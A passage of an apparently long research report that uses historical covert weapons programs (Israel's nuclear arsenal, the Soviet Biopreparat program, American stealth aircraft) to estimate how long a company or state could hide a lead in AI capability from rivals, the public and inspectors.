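# How long large covert weapons programs stayed hidden and how they were exposed

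## What it means for a weapons program to be hidden or exposed

A covert weapons program develops or builds weapons while its owners hide all or part of the work from rivals, inspectors, the public or most of their own government. Some have been very large. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons organization, Biopreparat, under cover of a civilian drug industry. The United States flew stealth aircraft for years before admitting it had any. Iraq built uranium plants it never declared to inspectors, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold the machinery for making bomb material to Libya and other states through private suppliers.

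Governments and the public can know different things about the same weapons program, as Israel's nuclear arsenal shows. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson 2018), a study of declassified American documents, reports that the US government had determined by 1969 that Israel possessed a weapon, and that the Nixon administration then worked to keep this from the public. In October 1986, however, newspaper readers got better information about the arsenal's size than the official US estimate provided. A London newspaper published the account and photographs of Mordechai Vanunu, a former employee at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, which indicated that Israel had between 100 and 200 weapons. US intelligence at the time estimated 20 to 30, according to the former US intelligence officer Keith Hansen (2011) in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*.

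### Which fact, and hidden from whom

How long a weapons program stayed secret depends on which fact was hidden and from whom. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen starts from a distinction that the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew in 1988. A secret is deep when outsiders do not know there is anything to find out, and shallow when they know that someone is withholding something but not what it is. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it.

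Pozen's example of the wartime atomic bomb shows that how secret a program seems depends on which fact about it is considered. Everyone in the 1940s expected the US government to be developing new weapons, so at that level of description there was hardly a secret. But almost no outsider could have anticipated that one of the weapons was nuclear. Pozen has no general rule for choosing the right level of description, and there may not be one.

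Secrecy about a weapons program can cover its existence, purpose, scale, location, technical details and level of success. Outsiders can learn these in almost any order. By 1960 the CIA regarded Dimona as a "probable" weapons site, but Israel restricted American visits so tightly that the site's purpose stayed in dispute for years. India exploded a nuclear device at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, in May 1974. US analysts had known that spring that India was drilling there, but they thought it was searching for water or perhaps oil.

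A program's level of success is the layer most easily overlooked. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) reports that US officials knew Iraq, South Africa and India wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but not how far the work had got. A program's owners can also exaggerate its success. Brian Gordon's *Long-Term Deception* describes how British observers of Germany's air force between the wars did not realize that some of its aircraft still lacked suitable weapons. The German government had noticed how much the British feared German airpower, and was happy to look stronger than it was.

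Covert weapons programs commonly use cover and compartmentation to stay hidden. Cover is a legitimate activity, such as a drug company or a civilian reactor, that accounts for the visible parts of a program, so it mainly hides the program's purpose. Compartmentation gives each participant only the information the job needs, which keeps most insiders from learning the scale or purpose of the whole program.

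A weapons program can be hidden from several audiences, which have different ways of learning about it. A rival's intelligence service has spies and satellites but no duty to publish what it finds. International inspectors have legal access to some sites but depend on governments for many of their leads. The public learns mostly from the press and official announcements. The audiences also include most of the program's own government. The United States has long run "black programs", whose existence it does not acknowledge, and officials without the right clearance know no more about them than the public does. Pozen argues that which kinds of officials know a secret can matter more than how many do. In his example, a few Justice Department lawyers who are told of a CIA assassination plot may try to stop it or take their objections elsewhere in government.

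Governments that learn of a secret weapons program do not always reveal it to others. Carnegie and Carson examined thirteen cases in which a state pursued nuclear weapons in secret after the late 1960s, and judged that the United States deliberately obscured what it knew in five of them: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and, before 1990, Iraq. They explain this with a simple game-theoretic model of an enforcer, a violator and a third state that is still keeping the rules. Exposure benefits the enforcer if it would make the violator back down, or if the third state would keep the rules regardless. If neither is true, exposure gives a worried neighbor a reason to arm and shows other states that violations are more common than they had thought. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told President Nixon in July 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself."

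All thirteen cases fit the theory, though the two political scientists coded the cases themselves and concede that Pakistan's has more than one explanation. They count a program as "publicized" if Washington shared its intelligence privately with other governments, so not all of the eight programs they coded that way were public knowledge. Brazil's, for example, stayed secret through the 1970s and 1980s.

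In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson argue that states often want to reveal another state's violations but hold back for fear of exposing how they found out. An inspection agency that can keep secrets eases this problem because governments can share intelligence with it privately.

### Four dates

Comparing programs requires fixed points, and four dates are enough for most purposes.

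Carnegie and Carson date the *start* of a nuclear weapons program by any of three signs: a decision by cabinet-level officials, movement toward building a weapon, or work on technology that has no other use. Some programs have no clear start. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses political scientist Vipin Narang's distinction between "hiding", in which a state pursues the bomb in secret, and "hedging", in which it builds up the ability to make one but puts off the full commitment. When a state moves from hedging to hiding, historians disagree about when its program began.

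*First suspicion* is the earliest date on which an outsider is recorded as suspecting that the program existed. This date can only move earlier as archives open. Carnegie and Carson had to leave Yugoslavia out of their study because key US documents on the country were still classified.

*Confident assessment* is the date a rival's intelligence service or an inspectorate considered the program's existence and rough scale established. *Public exposure* is the date the program became publicly known, whether through admission, announcement, inspection or the press. The *concealment period* runs from the program's start to the date a named audience knew about it, so a single program has a different period for each audience.

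Israel's program was publicly exposed before US intelligence had confidently assessed it, even though Israel has never acknowledged the arsenal. US intelligence was convinced by the late 1950s that Israel had a secret weapons program, so first suspicion dates from no later than then. Carnegie and Carson date the American finding that Israel had a weapon to 1969, while Hansen cites a 1974 estimate of ten to twenty weapons. Since a confident assessment includes rough scale, 1974 is the better choice. The *New York Times* had already reported, in July 1970, that the US government assumed Israel had a bomb or the parts for one. The program's existence stayed hidden from American intelligence for a few years at most and from newspaper readers for over a decade, and both misjudged its scale until 1986.

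All of this works only for programs that eventually came to light, a bias that any comparison of them has to reckon with.

### How outsiders find out

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, in *What is Intelligence?*, lists six kinds of source: intercepted signals, imagery, physical measurements, human sources, published material and geospatial analysis. For covert weapons programs, trade records and inspections are important enough to treat separately.

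Human sources include agents, who report from inside a program; defectors, who leave and tell a foreign government; and whistleblowers, who report wrongdoing to an authority or the public, as Vanunu did. They can reveal a program's purpose and location, which are hard to learn any other way. In *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, the US National Academies call human intelligence the surest way to find a hidden weapons store, and point out that a government can never be certain that everyone in a secret program has stayed loyal. But sources may lie, exaggerate or know less than they claim, and they are harder to check when another country's intelligence service runs them and shares only their reports.

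Intercepted communications can reveal plans, orders and contacts between people who should have no dealings with each other. Interception reveals little when people encrypt their messages or say nothing. Before India's nuclear tests of May 1998, the US National Security Agency obtained no relevant intercepts, and the CIA could not recruit anyone who knew of the preparations. US officials learned of the first tests from CNN.

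Satellite and aerial images are best at showing construction and movement. American analysts followed the building of North Korea's reactor complex at Yongbyon throughout the 1980s without anyone on the ground. Images reveal much less about what happens indoors, and analysts can misread what they see, as they did with the drilling at Pokhran. Small objects are practically impossible to find this way. The National Academies note that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of nuclear weapons and look like any other from above.

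Environmental samples, which are traces of material in air, soil, water or waste, give evidence that is very hard to dispute. Before the U-2 spy plane began flying in 1956, a secret US Air Force unit sampled fallout and used other techniques to produce data on Soviet nuclear tests and plutonium stocks. Michael Lehman's *Nuclear Fallout and US Weapons Policy 1940-1964* (2016) calls the data remarkably accurate. In the early 1990s, inspectors learned from samples of North Korean nuclear waste that the country had separated more plutonium than the 90 grams it admitted to. But sampling works only if a program releases material and someone can get close enough to collect it. Radiation from stored bomb material is detectable only within about 100 meters.

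Trade records show purchases that make little sense for the stated purpose. The CIA learned of a Norwegian sale to Israel of heavy water, which some plutonium-producing reactors need. But many of the goods also have ordinary uses, and a middleman can hide the buyer's identity.

Inspectors can measure material, read operating records and interview staff at a site, but only to the extent that the host country has agreed. In the 1960s, Israel limited how often American inspectors could visit its nuclear reactor at Dimona and how long they could stay, and the visits did not settle whether the site was part of a weapons program.

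Alex Bollfrass compared declassified Cold War estimates with what nuclear programs had actually achieved. He reports in Good Authority that US and British assessments were right well over 90 percent of the time. That figure probably overstates how accurate the assessments were, because the count is likely to include many easy calls about countries that were doing very little. Since the 1960s, underestimates of a country's progress have been ten times as common as overestimates. Assessments were worse for large and complex programs, and better where IAEA inspections were stricter, even if the inspectors only checked the records of declared plants. Heavy reliance on imports also made assessments less accurate, which is surprising because foreign orders should leave a trail. These findings suggest that intelligence services often suspect a program fairly promptly but are slower to recognize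 its scale and progress.

### The treaties, and what enrichment is

Three treaties determine whether a weapons program must hide from inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, which are accounting and inspections to check that nuclear material stays in civilian use. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons and has an inspectorate, and its members may request short-notice "challenge" inspections at any facility in any member state. No member had used that right by mid-2026, according to Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions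 on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

Safeguards were weaker in practice than they sound. Until 1991, according to Carnegie and Carson, IAEA inspectors visited only the facilities a state chose to declare, and the agency had never carried out a special inspection of a suspect site.

Nuclear monitoring concentrates on material rather than bomb designs because the material is harder to produce. A bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactors, or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7 percent is uranium-235, a slightly lighter form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235. Gas centrifuges do this by spinning uranium in the form of a gas, and calutrons do it with magnets. Most power reactors need uranium with only a few percent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 percent.

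Record-keeping matters because the uranium leaving an enrichment plant has to add up to what went in, so an inspector with honest records can estimate how much bomb material the plant could have made. In an example from the National Academies, a plant takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium containing 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. It produces 4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which hold 3.6 kilograms of the uranium-235, and 996 kilograms of leftover uranium, which hold the other 3.5. An enrichment plant can also be entirely legal. A state can build one openly for reactor fuel and hide any weapons purpose, or build a second one elsewhere and hide its existence and location as well.

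### The question about AI

This report compares these programs to help answer how long a company or state could hide an *AI lead*, meaning AI more capable than any rival's, from rivals, the public and any inspectors. Scher judges AI research harder to detect than past covert weapons programs, because chips and data centers are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. Everyone knows that the leading AI companies exist, what they are trying to build and roughly where many of their data centers are. Such a company would have to hide its level of success, the layer that US intelligence so often missed in the nuclear cases.

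## Biopreparat: the Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972 and set up Biopreparat the following year, before the convention came into force in March 1975. Biopreparat used civilian work on vaccines and medicines as cover while it developed biological weapons and prepared to produce them.

Biopreparat was one part of a larger and older effort. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, traces Soviet work on biological weapons to a secret decree of 1928. He treats the program that began in the early 1970s as a second generation, meant to exploit genetic engineering. The Ministry of Defense had its own institutes throughout, and the health and agriculture ministries and the Academy of Sciences contributed.

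### Why Moscow broke a treaty it had just signed

Zilinskas places the decision between 1969 and 1971, when President Nixon was closing down the American program. He attributes much of it to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who was one of two scientific advisers to the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee. Soviet biology had fallen well behind the West's, and Ovchinnikov seems to have concluded that the party would pay for it to catch up only if it expected weapons in return. He may have said that the leadership would not fund ten drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

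The evidence for this account is thin. Historians know of Ovchinnikov's memorandum to the party only from Vladimir Pasechnik, who later defected and who had heard about it from friends but never read it. Russia still keeps the papers on the decision classified. Most of the insiders who have talked worked in Biopreparat, where even managers lacked the clearance to know what the Politburo and the military's General Staff had decided.

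Soviet officials also doubted, or claimed to doubt, that the Americans had stopped. The health minister toured former US weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB lecturers told Soviet scientists that the United States was still doing offensive work and that the Soviet Union therefore had to do the same.

The US government had encouraged this belief in the late 1960s through a covert disinformation campaign implying that it had a secret biological weapons program. Milton Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program: A History* (2012), according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary by the Federation of American Scientists. The campaign's effect is uncertain because the Politburo papers that have come to light never mention it.

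Cheating carried little risk because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. The Soviet Union declared that it had no biological weapons when it ratified the convention in 1975.

### A cover story behind the cover story

Biopreparat's civilian cover was partly true. Perhaps 15 percent of its institutes' work was ordinary medical work, which employees and neighbors could talk about. People who needed to know more were told a second cover story, that the institute was secretly working on defenses against biological attack, which the Biological Weapons Convention allows. Only a much smaller group officially knew that the work was offensive. At the virus institute in Koltsovo, Siberia, about 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance.

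The second story made the cover much stronger, because an employee who saw through the civilian story would find what looked like a legitimate military secret and a patriotic reason to keep it.

Even institute directors had to infer the program's purpose. Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, told the journalist Mark Urban in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret* (1993) that nobody ever directly explained to him what it was for. He worked it out from top-secret documents, and learned that the work violated the Biological Weapons Convention only after he had defected. Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist at the Obolensk institute near Moscow, said scornfully that only a child could have missed the purpose. Both men could be right, since it was easier to guess that the work was for weapons than to know it was illegal. *Pravda* reported that the convention had come into force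 but did not print the articles containing the ban.

Estimates of the program's size come mainly from defectors. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat then called Kanatjan Alibekov, put the entire program at about 70,000 people. Jonathan Tucker's *Bioweapons from Russia* (1999) gives Alibek's breakdown: some 40,000 in Biopreparat (about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers), roughly 15,000 at military institutes, about 10,000 under the agriculture ministry, and smaller groups elsewhere. Urban gives Biopreparat only 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year in the 1980s, and probably got these figures from Pasechnik.

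No published payroll supports either number. Alibek had the better view of the whole organization, which favors the higher one. But both numbers count everyone who worked in the program. If other institutes resembled Koltsovo, only a small fraction of those people knew its full purpose, which matters when estimating how many could have given it away.

Sources also disagree on the number of sites. Tucker lists 47 non-military facilities and five military ones, while Leitenberg and Zilinskas write of three Ministry of Defense facilities. The difference in the military count may depend on whether one includes a test site in the Aral Sea and a military medical academy.

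### Sverdlovsk, 1979

In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals normally closed to foreigners. At least 68 people died, many of them from a neighborhood just downwind of a military installation called Compound 19. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) collects the declassified American documents on what followed.

News of the outbreak took six months to get out. In October 1979 a Russian-language émigré newspaper in Frankfurt reported, without details, that a germ accident had killed thousands of people. That month the CIA relayed an émigré's account of 40 to 60 deaths. The agency already suspected that Sverdlovsk had a biological warfare installation, but found too little evidence to connect the deaths to weapons. Its analysts also thought it would be surprising if the Soviets were working with an agent for which they had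 no effective vaccine or antidote.

After the émigré newspaper printed a fuller account early in 1980, American analysts reexamined satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defense minister had visited the city. The United States had held this evidence of the accident for most of a year without recognizing it.

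The Soviet government said that the victims had eaten tainted meat, a plausible story because anthrax occurred naturally in the area. American analysts rejected it. They believed that spores had escaped into the air and that people had later died from eating meat from contaminated cattle, which would explain why the deaths continued for nearly two months.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned for a ban on biological weapons, reviewed the intelligence at the CIA's request and was not convinced. The agency was relying mostly on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. Meselson doubted the sources because he saw no evidence in the reports of the intestinal form of the disease, which people catch from infected meat. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported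 human ones, as would be expected if infected meat had caused the outbreak.

Meselson also had reason to distrust the accusers. US officials were claiming that Soviet allies had used a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigations he took part in helped show that the charge was unsubstantiated. In April 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present autopsy data at meetings in the United States, and he called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

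These were mostly good reasons to doubt the American case, but they gave weaker support to the Soviet one because Moscow had chosen what data to show and refused to let investigators into the city. After a 1986 meeting with Meselson, State Department officials noted that he had not asked his Soviet contacts tough questions.

Outsiders disproved the tainted-meat story once they could work in Sverdlovsk. Meselson led a team there in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores. The team used interviews and official lists to work out where people had been, and found that nearly all the victims had been inside a narrow strip running southeast from Compound 19, in line with the wind. Older research, by then rediscovered, indicated that a single release could cause deaths over many weeks. In November 1994 Meselson and his colleagues concluded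 in *Science* that the spores had come from the military installation. People from the Soviet program later blamed maintenance staff for failing to replace a filter.

Even after this, experts disagreed about what Compound 19 was for. Meselson thought the amount released was small enough to be consistent with defensive research. American weapons veterans found his estimate laughable, and Alibek said the site had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

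### Why satellites and intercepts were not enough

American accusations became firmer during the 1980s, but the evidence improved only slowly. In October 1981, a US Army summary rated it highly probable that the Soviets still had anthrax for use in war, but only "possible" that they still had an active program at Sverdlovsk. The US government first formally reported Soviet violations of the convention to Congress in January 1984, according to the State Department (2025). Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe the intelligence of the 1970s as meager and often dubious, and that of the 1980s as only a little better.

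The program was hard to expose partly because its buildings had more than one possible use. David Kelly (2002), a British inspector who helped investigate the program, writes in *Verification Yearbook 2002* that all the sites visited in Russia were capable of both peaceful and military work. From above, a weapons plant could look like a vaccine factory. And since the Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research, even proof that a laboratory was handling dangerous microbes would not have shown a violation. Inspectors might have settled such questions by looking inside and asking for records, but there were none at the time.

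The motive was also hard to see. The United States had given up biological weapons, and the Soviet Union had nuclear ones. Pasechnik doubted that the biological shells his institute worked on would have been much use in battle. Analysts in 1985 had no good explanation for why a nuclear superpower would risk being caught with such weapons, and historians still don't. After about a decade of interviews and research, Leitenberg and Zilinskas could not establish whether the intended target was the United States, China or Europe.

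### What Pasechnik changed

Pasechnik defected in late October 1989 during a business trip to Britain. (Zilinskas gives March 1989, unlike the other accounts.) He described a network of institutes far bigger and more ambitious than Western governments had understood, and British officials quietly shared his account with the Americans.

By then, Kelly writes, both governments had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence suggesting an offensive program, but it took Pasechnik to make the nature and scale of the work credible enough for senior policymakers to act. He could explain what people did inside the buildings. He knew his own institute and several others in Biopreparat well, but knew much less about the military side.

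The British and American governments kept the matter private. President Bush met Mikhail Gorbachev at Malta in early December 1989 but did not raise it. On May 14, 1990, the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. They said they had information about a large secret program, and they wanted to settle the matter without public discussion. Three days later, Secretary of State James Baker handed a paper on the program to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in the back of a limousine, with only two interpreters present. Bush raised it with Gorbachev at Camp David in June.

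The two governments kept quiet because they did not want to weaken Gorbachev, who was negotiating over Germany and arms control while losing control at home. In the nuclear cases, by contrast, Carnegie and Carson found that Washington kept quiet because it feared that exposure would encourage other states to arm.

By this point the public had heard American accusations for a decade, but had not heard the evidence that convinced both governments. Russia's public admission came nearly two and a half years after Pasechnik defected. The British press did not name him until January 1993, when Urban published the first interview with him. The reports British and American visitors later wrote on the Soviet sites were still classified when Kelly wrote in 2002.

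### The cover-up inside the Soviet government

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) contains translations of internal papers that Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official, had kept. The papers show that the government was also hiding the program from many of its own officials.

The Politburo was worried about inspections even before Pasechnik left. By November 1986 its members were discussing when to destroy weapon stocks and filling lines, because the chemical weapons treaty being negotiated would bring foreign inspectors into the country. The military and Biopreparat repeatedly won extensions, and advanced research continued.

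Pasechnik's defection forced Soviet officials to decide what to say, and in December 1989 they chose to keep insisting that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. But on January 5, 1990, the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft resolution that proposed telling the West that the accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans. Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said about never having had biological weapons. The deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the wording the next day. Two Central Committee staff members still complained that he should never have circulated it, even to so few people.

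The day after the joint protest in May, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of military industry, sent Gorbachev a letter describing the program. Hoffman finds the letter so selective that he concludes officials were lying to their own president. Accounts differ on how much Gorbachev already knew. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's earlier role unclear, while Urban found it hard to believe that Gorbachev had not demanded an explanation after so many Western complaints.

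In late July a group of officials met in Zaikov's office to draft Shevardnadze's reply to Baker. The reply included the sentence "We have no biological weapons." Shevardnadze later alluded to the episode in his memoirs, where he wrote that lying is always unproductive.

### The January 1991 visits

Under this pressure Gorbachev invited a joint British and American team to visit Biopreparat sites. The two sides then spent months negotiating which sites the team would see, for how long and on what terms, which gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well, at Chekhov, Obolensk, Koltsovo and Leningrad.

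Kelly describes disputes over access at nearly every site. At Obolensk, officials closed off the plague laboratories and test chambers, claiming a quarantine. At Koltsovo, technical staff said they were studying smallpox, but senior officials denied it. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said equipment for testing weapons was part of an agricultural project.

The inspectors left more suspicious than they had arrived, because they had seen facilities that made little sense for the stated civilian work and heard explanations they did not believe. But they had found no weapon or document that would have convinced a skeptic. The inspections mainly confirmed what Pasechnik had said, and without his account the inspectors would have had trouble judging what they saw.

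The Soviet government insisted on visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had belonged to the US weapons program before 1969. The visitors found derelict filling lines and old storage bunkers, and claimed the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

### Yeltsin, Alibek and the trilateral agreement

The Soviet Union dissolved that month. Boris Yeltsin, now president of Russia, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about it. In February 1992 he told Bush privately that the American accusations were true. On April 11 he publicly acknowledged the program and ordered an end to it. In an interview that spring he said, "We are still deceiving you, Mr. Bush." He explained that some of his own experts had tried to keep the truth from him.

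Alibek defected to the United States later in 1992. His senior position had given him a broader view of the program than Pasechnik had, and he had been on the Soviet side during both the visits to Soviet sites and the return visits to American sites. He confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived the Western team. The US government still did not learn the full extent of one of the largest plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, until a US team visited it in 1995.

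British and American officials soon doubted that Yeltsin's order was taking effect. In August 1992, after hearing from another defector, they wrote privately to the Russian foreign minister that parts of the program were continuing without Yeltsin's knowledge. The next month, the three governments signed an agreement in which Russia said it had stopped offensive research and agreed to let the other two visit any non-military biological site at any time.

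The visits in 1993 and 1994 covered three more Russian sites and Obolensk again. All three new sites showed signs of biological weapons activity since 1975. The process then stalled over access to the military sites. Russian negotiators wanted to settle the rules first, including time limits and narrow definitions of a site. They also wanted equal access to Western facilities, including some in other countries.

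The prospect of reciprocal Russian visits to two of its sites in the United States alarmed Pfizer so much that it agreed only after Vice President Al Gore stepped in. The drug industry's hostility later contributed to Washington's rejection, in 2001, of a plan to add inspections to the convention. The trilateral process ended with an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister that Washington never answered. Some of the inspectors later used their experience in Iraq.

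### The military sites

No Western inspector has seen the core of the program. Kelly places Biopreparat at its periphery, where it supplied expertise and a respectable front for a military effort that stayed hidden. The main military institutes, at Kirov, Sergiyev Posad and Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk), remain closed to outsiders. Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the Soviet program and again denies that an offensive program existed.

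Experts disagree about what this secrecy means. Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that Russia might have kept parts of an offensive program, but that the situation could also be better than people feared, because nobody outside knew what had happened at the military institutes since 1992. The State Department was far more definite in April 2025, judging that Russia has an offensive program and that the Soviet one was "absorbed, not dismantled." Its public report cites renovations at the Sergiyev Posad institute and Russia's incomplete declarations, which are grounds for suspicion but do not prove that weapons work continues. The department may have stronger unpublished evidence, much as it did in 1990.

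Other parts of the old network are also hard to see into. In autumn 2026 a 28-year-old researcher died of an infection at an anti-plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia. By mid-October officials had ruled out pneumonic plague but not named the cause, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026). Knox reported in *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026) that the department had made a formal request. The death is not evidence of weapons work, but foreign governments had little information beyond what Moscow chose to tell them.

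### The four dates

The start date used here is 1973, when Moscow created Biopreparat. Soviet work on biological weapons goes back to 1928, but only the later program was banned by a treaty and so had to be hidden.

*First suspicion* came no later than October 1979, and probably earlier, because the CIA already suspected an installation in Sverdlovsk when the first reports of the outbreak arrived.

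The date of *confident assessment* is more debatable. Washington was formally accusing Moscow of violations by January 1984, so the date could be that year if knowing that the program existed is enough. But Wampler and Blanton judge that the accusations of the 1980s understated the program, so Washington had not yet established its rough scale. This suggests a date in the months after Pasechnik's defection, and no later than the joint protest of May 1990.

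The program was publicly exposed in April 1992, when Yeltsin acknowledged it. American accusations had been public for years, but Moscow denied them and respected scientists disputed the best-known piece of evidence.

Foreign intelligence services suspected the program within six years of its start, but they didn't understand its scale until about 17 years in, and the public had no confirmation until about 19 years in. The military institutes' work is still secret more than half a century after the program began.

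## American stealth aircraft

A stealth aircraft has a shape and surface that return very little radar energy to its source, so air defenses detect it late or not at all. The United States began developing such aircraft in 1974 and kept the work secret to protect a technical advantage. No treaty banned them, so Washington, unlike Moscow with Biopreparat, had no violation to conceal. The trade press reported the program within about two years, but the shape of the first operational aircraft stayed hidden until late 1988.

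Stealth aircraft were meant to be detectable by Soviet radars at only a tenth of the usual distance, according to the historian Peter Westwick (2021) in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*. Detection range depends on the fourth root of a target's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it looks to radar, so the cross-section had to shrink to a ten-thousandth. Designers relied mainly on the aircraft's shape, and less on coatings that absorb radar.

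Lockheed built two small test aircraft called Have Blue, and then the F-117 attack aircraft. Northrop built one experimental surveillance aircraft, Tacit Blue, and then the B-2 bomber.

| | Have Blue | F-117 | Tacit Blue | B-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work began | 1974 (first studies) | December 1978 | 1978 | 1981 (contract) |
| First flight | December 1977 | June 1981 | February 1982 | July 1989 |
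| Entered service | Never | October 1983 | Never | December 1993 |
| Officially acknowledged | August 1980, as unnamed flight tests | November 1988 | 1996 | August 1980, as a design study |
| First public display | Never | April 1990 | 1996 | November 1988 |
| First combat | None | December 1989 | None | March 1999 |

Writers date the F-117's unveiling either to 1988, when the Pentagon announced that the aircraft existed and released one photograph, or to April 21, 1990, when it was displayed at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990), even the crews' families had not seen the aircraft up close before the display. It had already fought in Panama by then.

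### The first leaks

Stealth work started at the lowest level of classification, and some of the theory behind it was never secret. The Pentagon moved the program to the highest level in 1976, according to Westwick, or in 1977, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981).

Either date was probably too late to hide the program's existence. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Stealth' plane*, published in August 1980, the trade publication *Aerospace Daily* reported on July 23, 1976, that Kelly Johnson, Lockheed's most famous designer, was building a one-man "Stealth aircraft" in Burbank, California. The report gave the aircraft's weight as 12,000 pounds and the program's cost as $90 million, and named the Pentagon research agency DARPA as its sponsor.

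Much less came out over the next four years, partly because an editor withheld an article at the Pentagon's request. Benjamin Schemmer of the *Armed Forces Journal* had written the fairly detailed piece from unclassified sources in June 1978. The 1979 edition of *Jane's All the World's Aircraft* included a single-seat Lockheed aircraft but wrongly described it as a reconnaissance plane, according to the news report *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details*. Careful readers of the trade press could know more about stealth than most members of Congress.

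### The announcement of August 1980

By 1980 the program's annual budget was perhaps 100 times its original size, and many more people had to know about it. That spring William Perry, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, extended briefings to more than 100 members and officials of Congress, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980) reports. In June the *Washington Post* mentioned a secret bomber that radar could not see. Perry then told Defense Secretary Harold Brown that the program's existence would not stay secret much longer and a controlled announcement would be better than a series of leaks.

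Fuller stories appeared in mid-August in *Aviation Week* and the *Post* and on ABC television. On August 20 Perry briefed the House Armed Services Committee and reminded it that absolute secrecy was essential. ABC broadcast drawings of the aircraft that evening. Two days later Brown and Perry confirmed at a press conference that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defenses could not intercept.

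Air Force Magazine's transcript *Pentagon News Conference* (1980) records a reporter objecting that the invisible bomber had been in the news since 1979. Brown replied, "Then why are you all here?" Perry said the techniques and their effectiveness would stay secret, as would the characteristics, funding and schedules of particular aircraft. Brown refused to name the contractors, although *Aerospace Daily* had named Lockheed four years earlier.

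The presidential election was less than three months away. President Carter had canceled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and his opponent, Ronald Reagan, was accusing him of neglecting defense. Reagan's senior defense adviser, William Van Cleave, called the announcement politically motivated and asked who had started the leaks.

Brown told a House subcommittee that he had considered saying nothing, discrediting the story or confirming it. He believed silence would amount to confirmation without limiting further reporting. Discrediting the story would mean deceiving the public, which he thought would be wrong and would not work. He believed confirming the program's existence while protecting the details would create a "firebreak."

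The subcommittee did not believe him, and concluded in February 1981 that the announcement was meant to make the administration look good in an election year. Four days before the press conference, Perry had offered Schemmer an update on the program and seemed anxious to have it in print by August 21. Schemmer testified that he had told Perry it was irresponsible to release the information, and *Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move* quotes him calling it "a directed leak for political purposes." Elmo Zumwalt, a retired admiral, testified that according to his sources the president had also ordered the earlier leaks, to create an excuse for the announcement. Carter denied it, and the subcommittee could not establish who was right.

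The subcommittee's verdict is hard to dismiss as partisan, since Democrats held the majority and were judging a Democratic administration. But Brown's explanation could also be true. Perry had good reason to expect more leaks, partly because he had widened the briefings himself. The election also gave the administration a reason to make an announcement rather than stay silent.

The subcommittee probably overestimated the damage. General Richard Ellis, who commanded the US bomber force, had warned that giving the Soviets years of notice would "sound the death knell" of the new bomber. Yet the F-117's shape stayed secret for eight more years. In 1991 Iraq's large radar-based defenses failed to bring down any stealth aircraft, though these aircraft never faced the Soviet Union's defenses.

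### How the Air Force hid the F-117

Brown and Perry had spoken of flight tests and a possible bomber, but not of the Air Force's December 1978 decision to build an operational attack aircraft.

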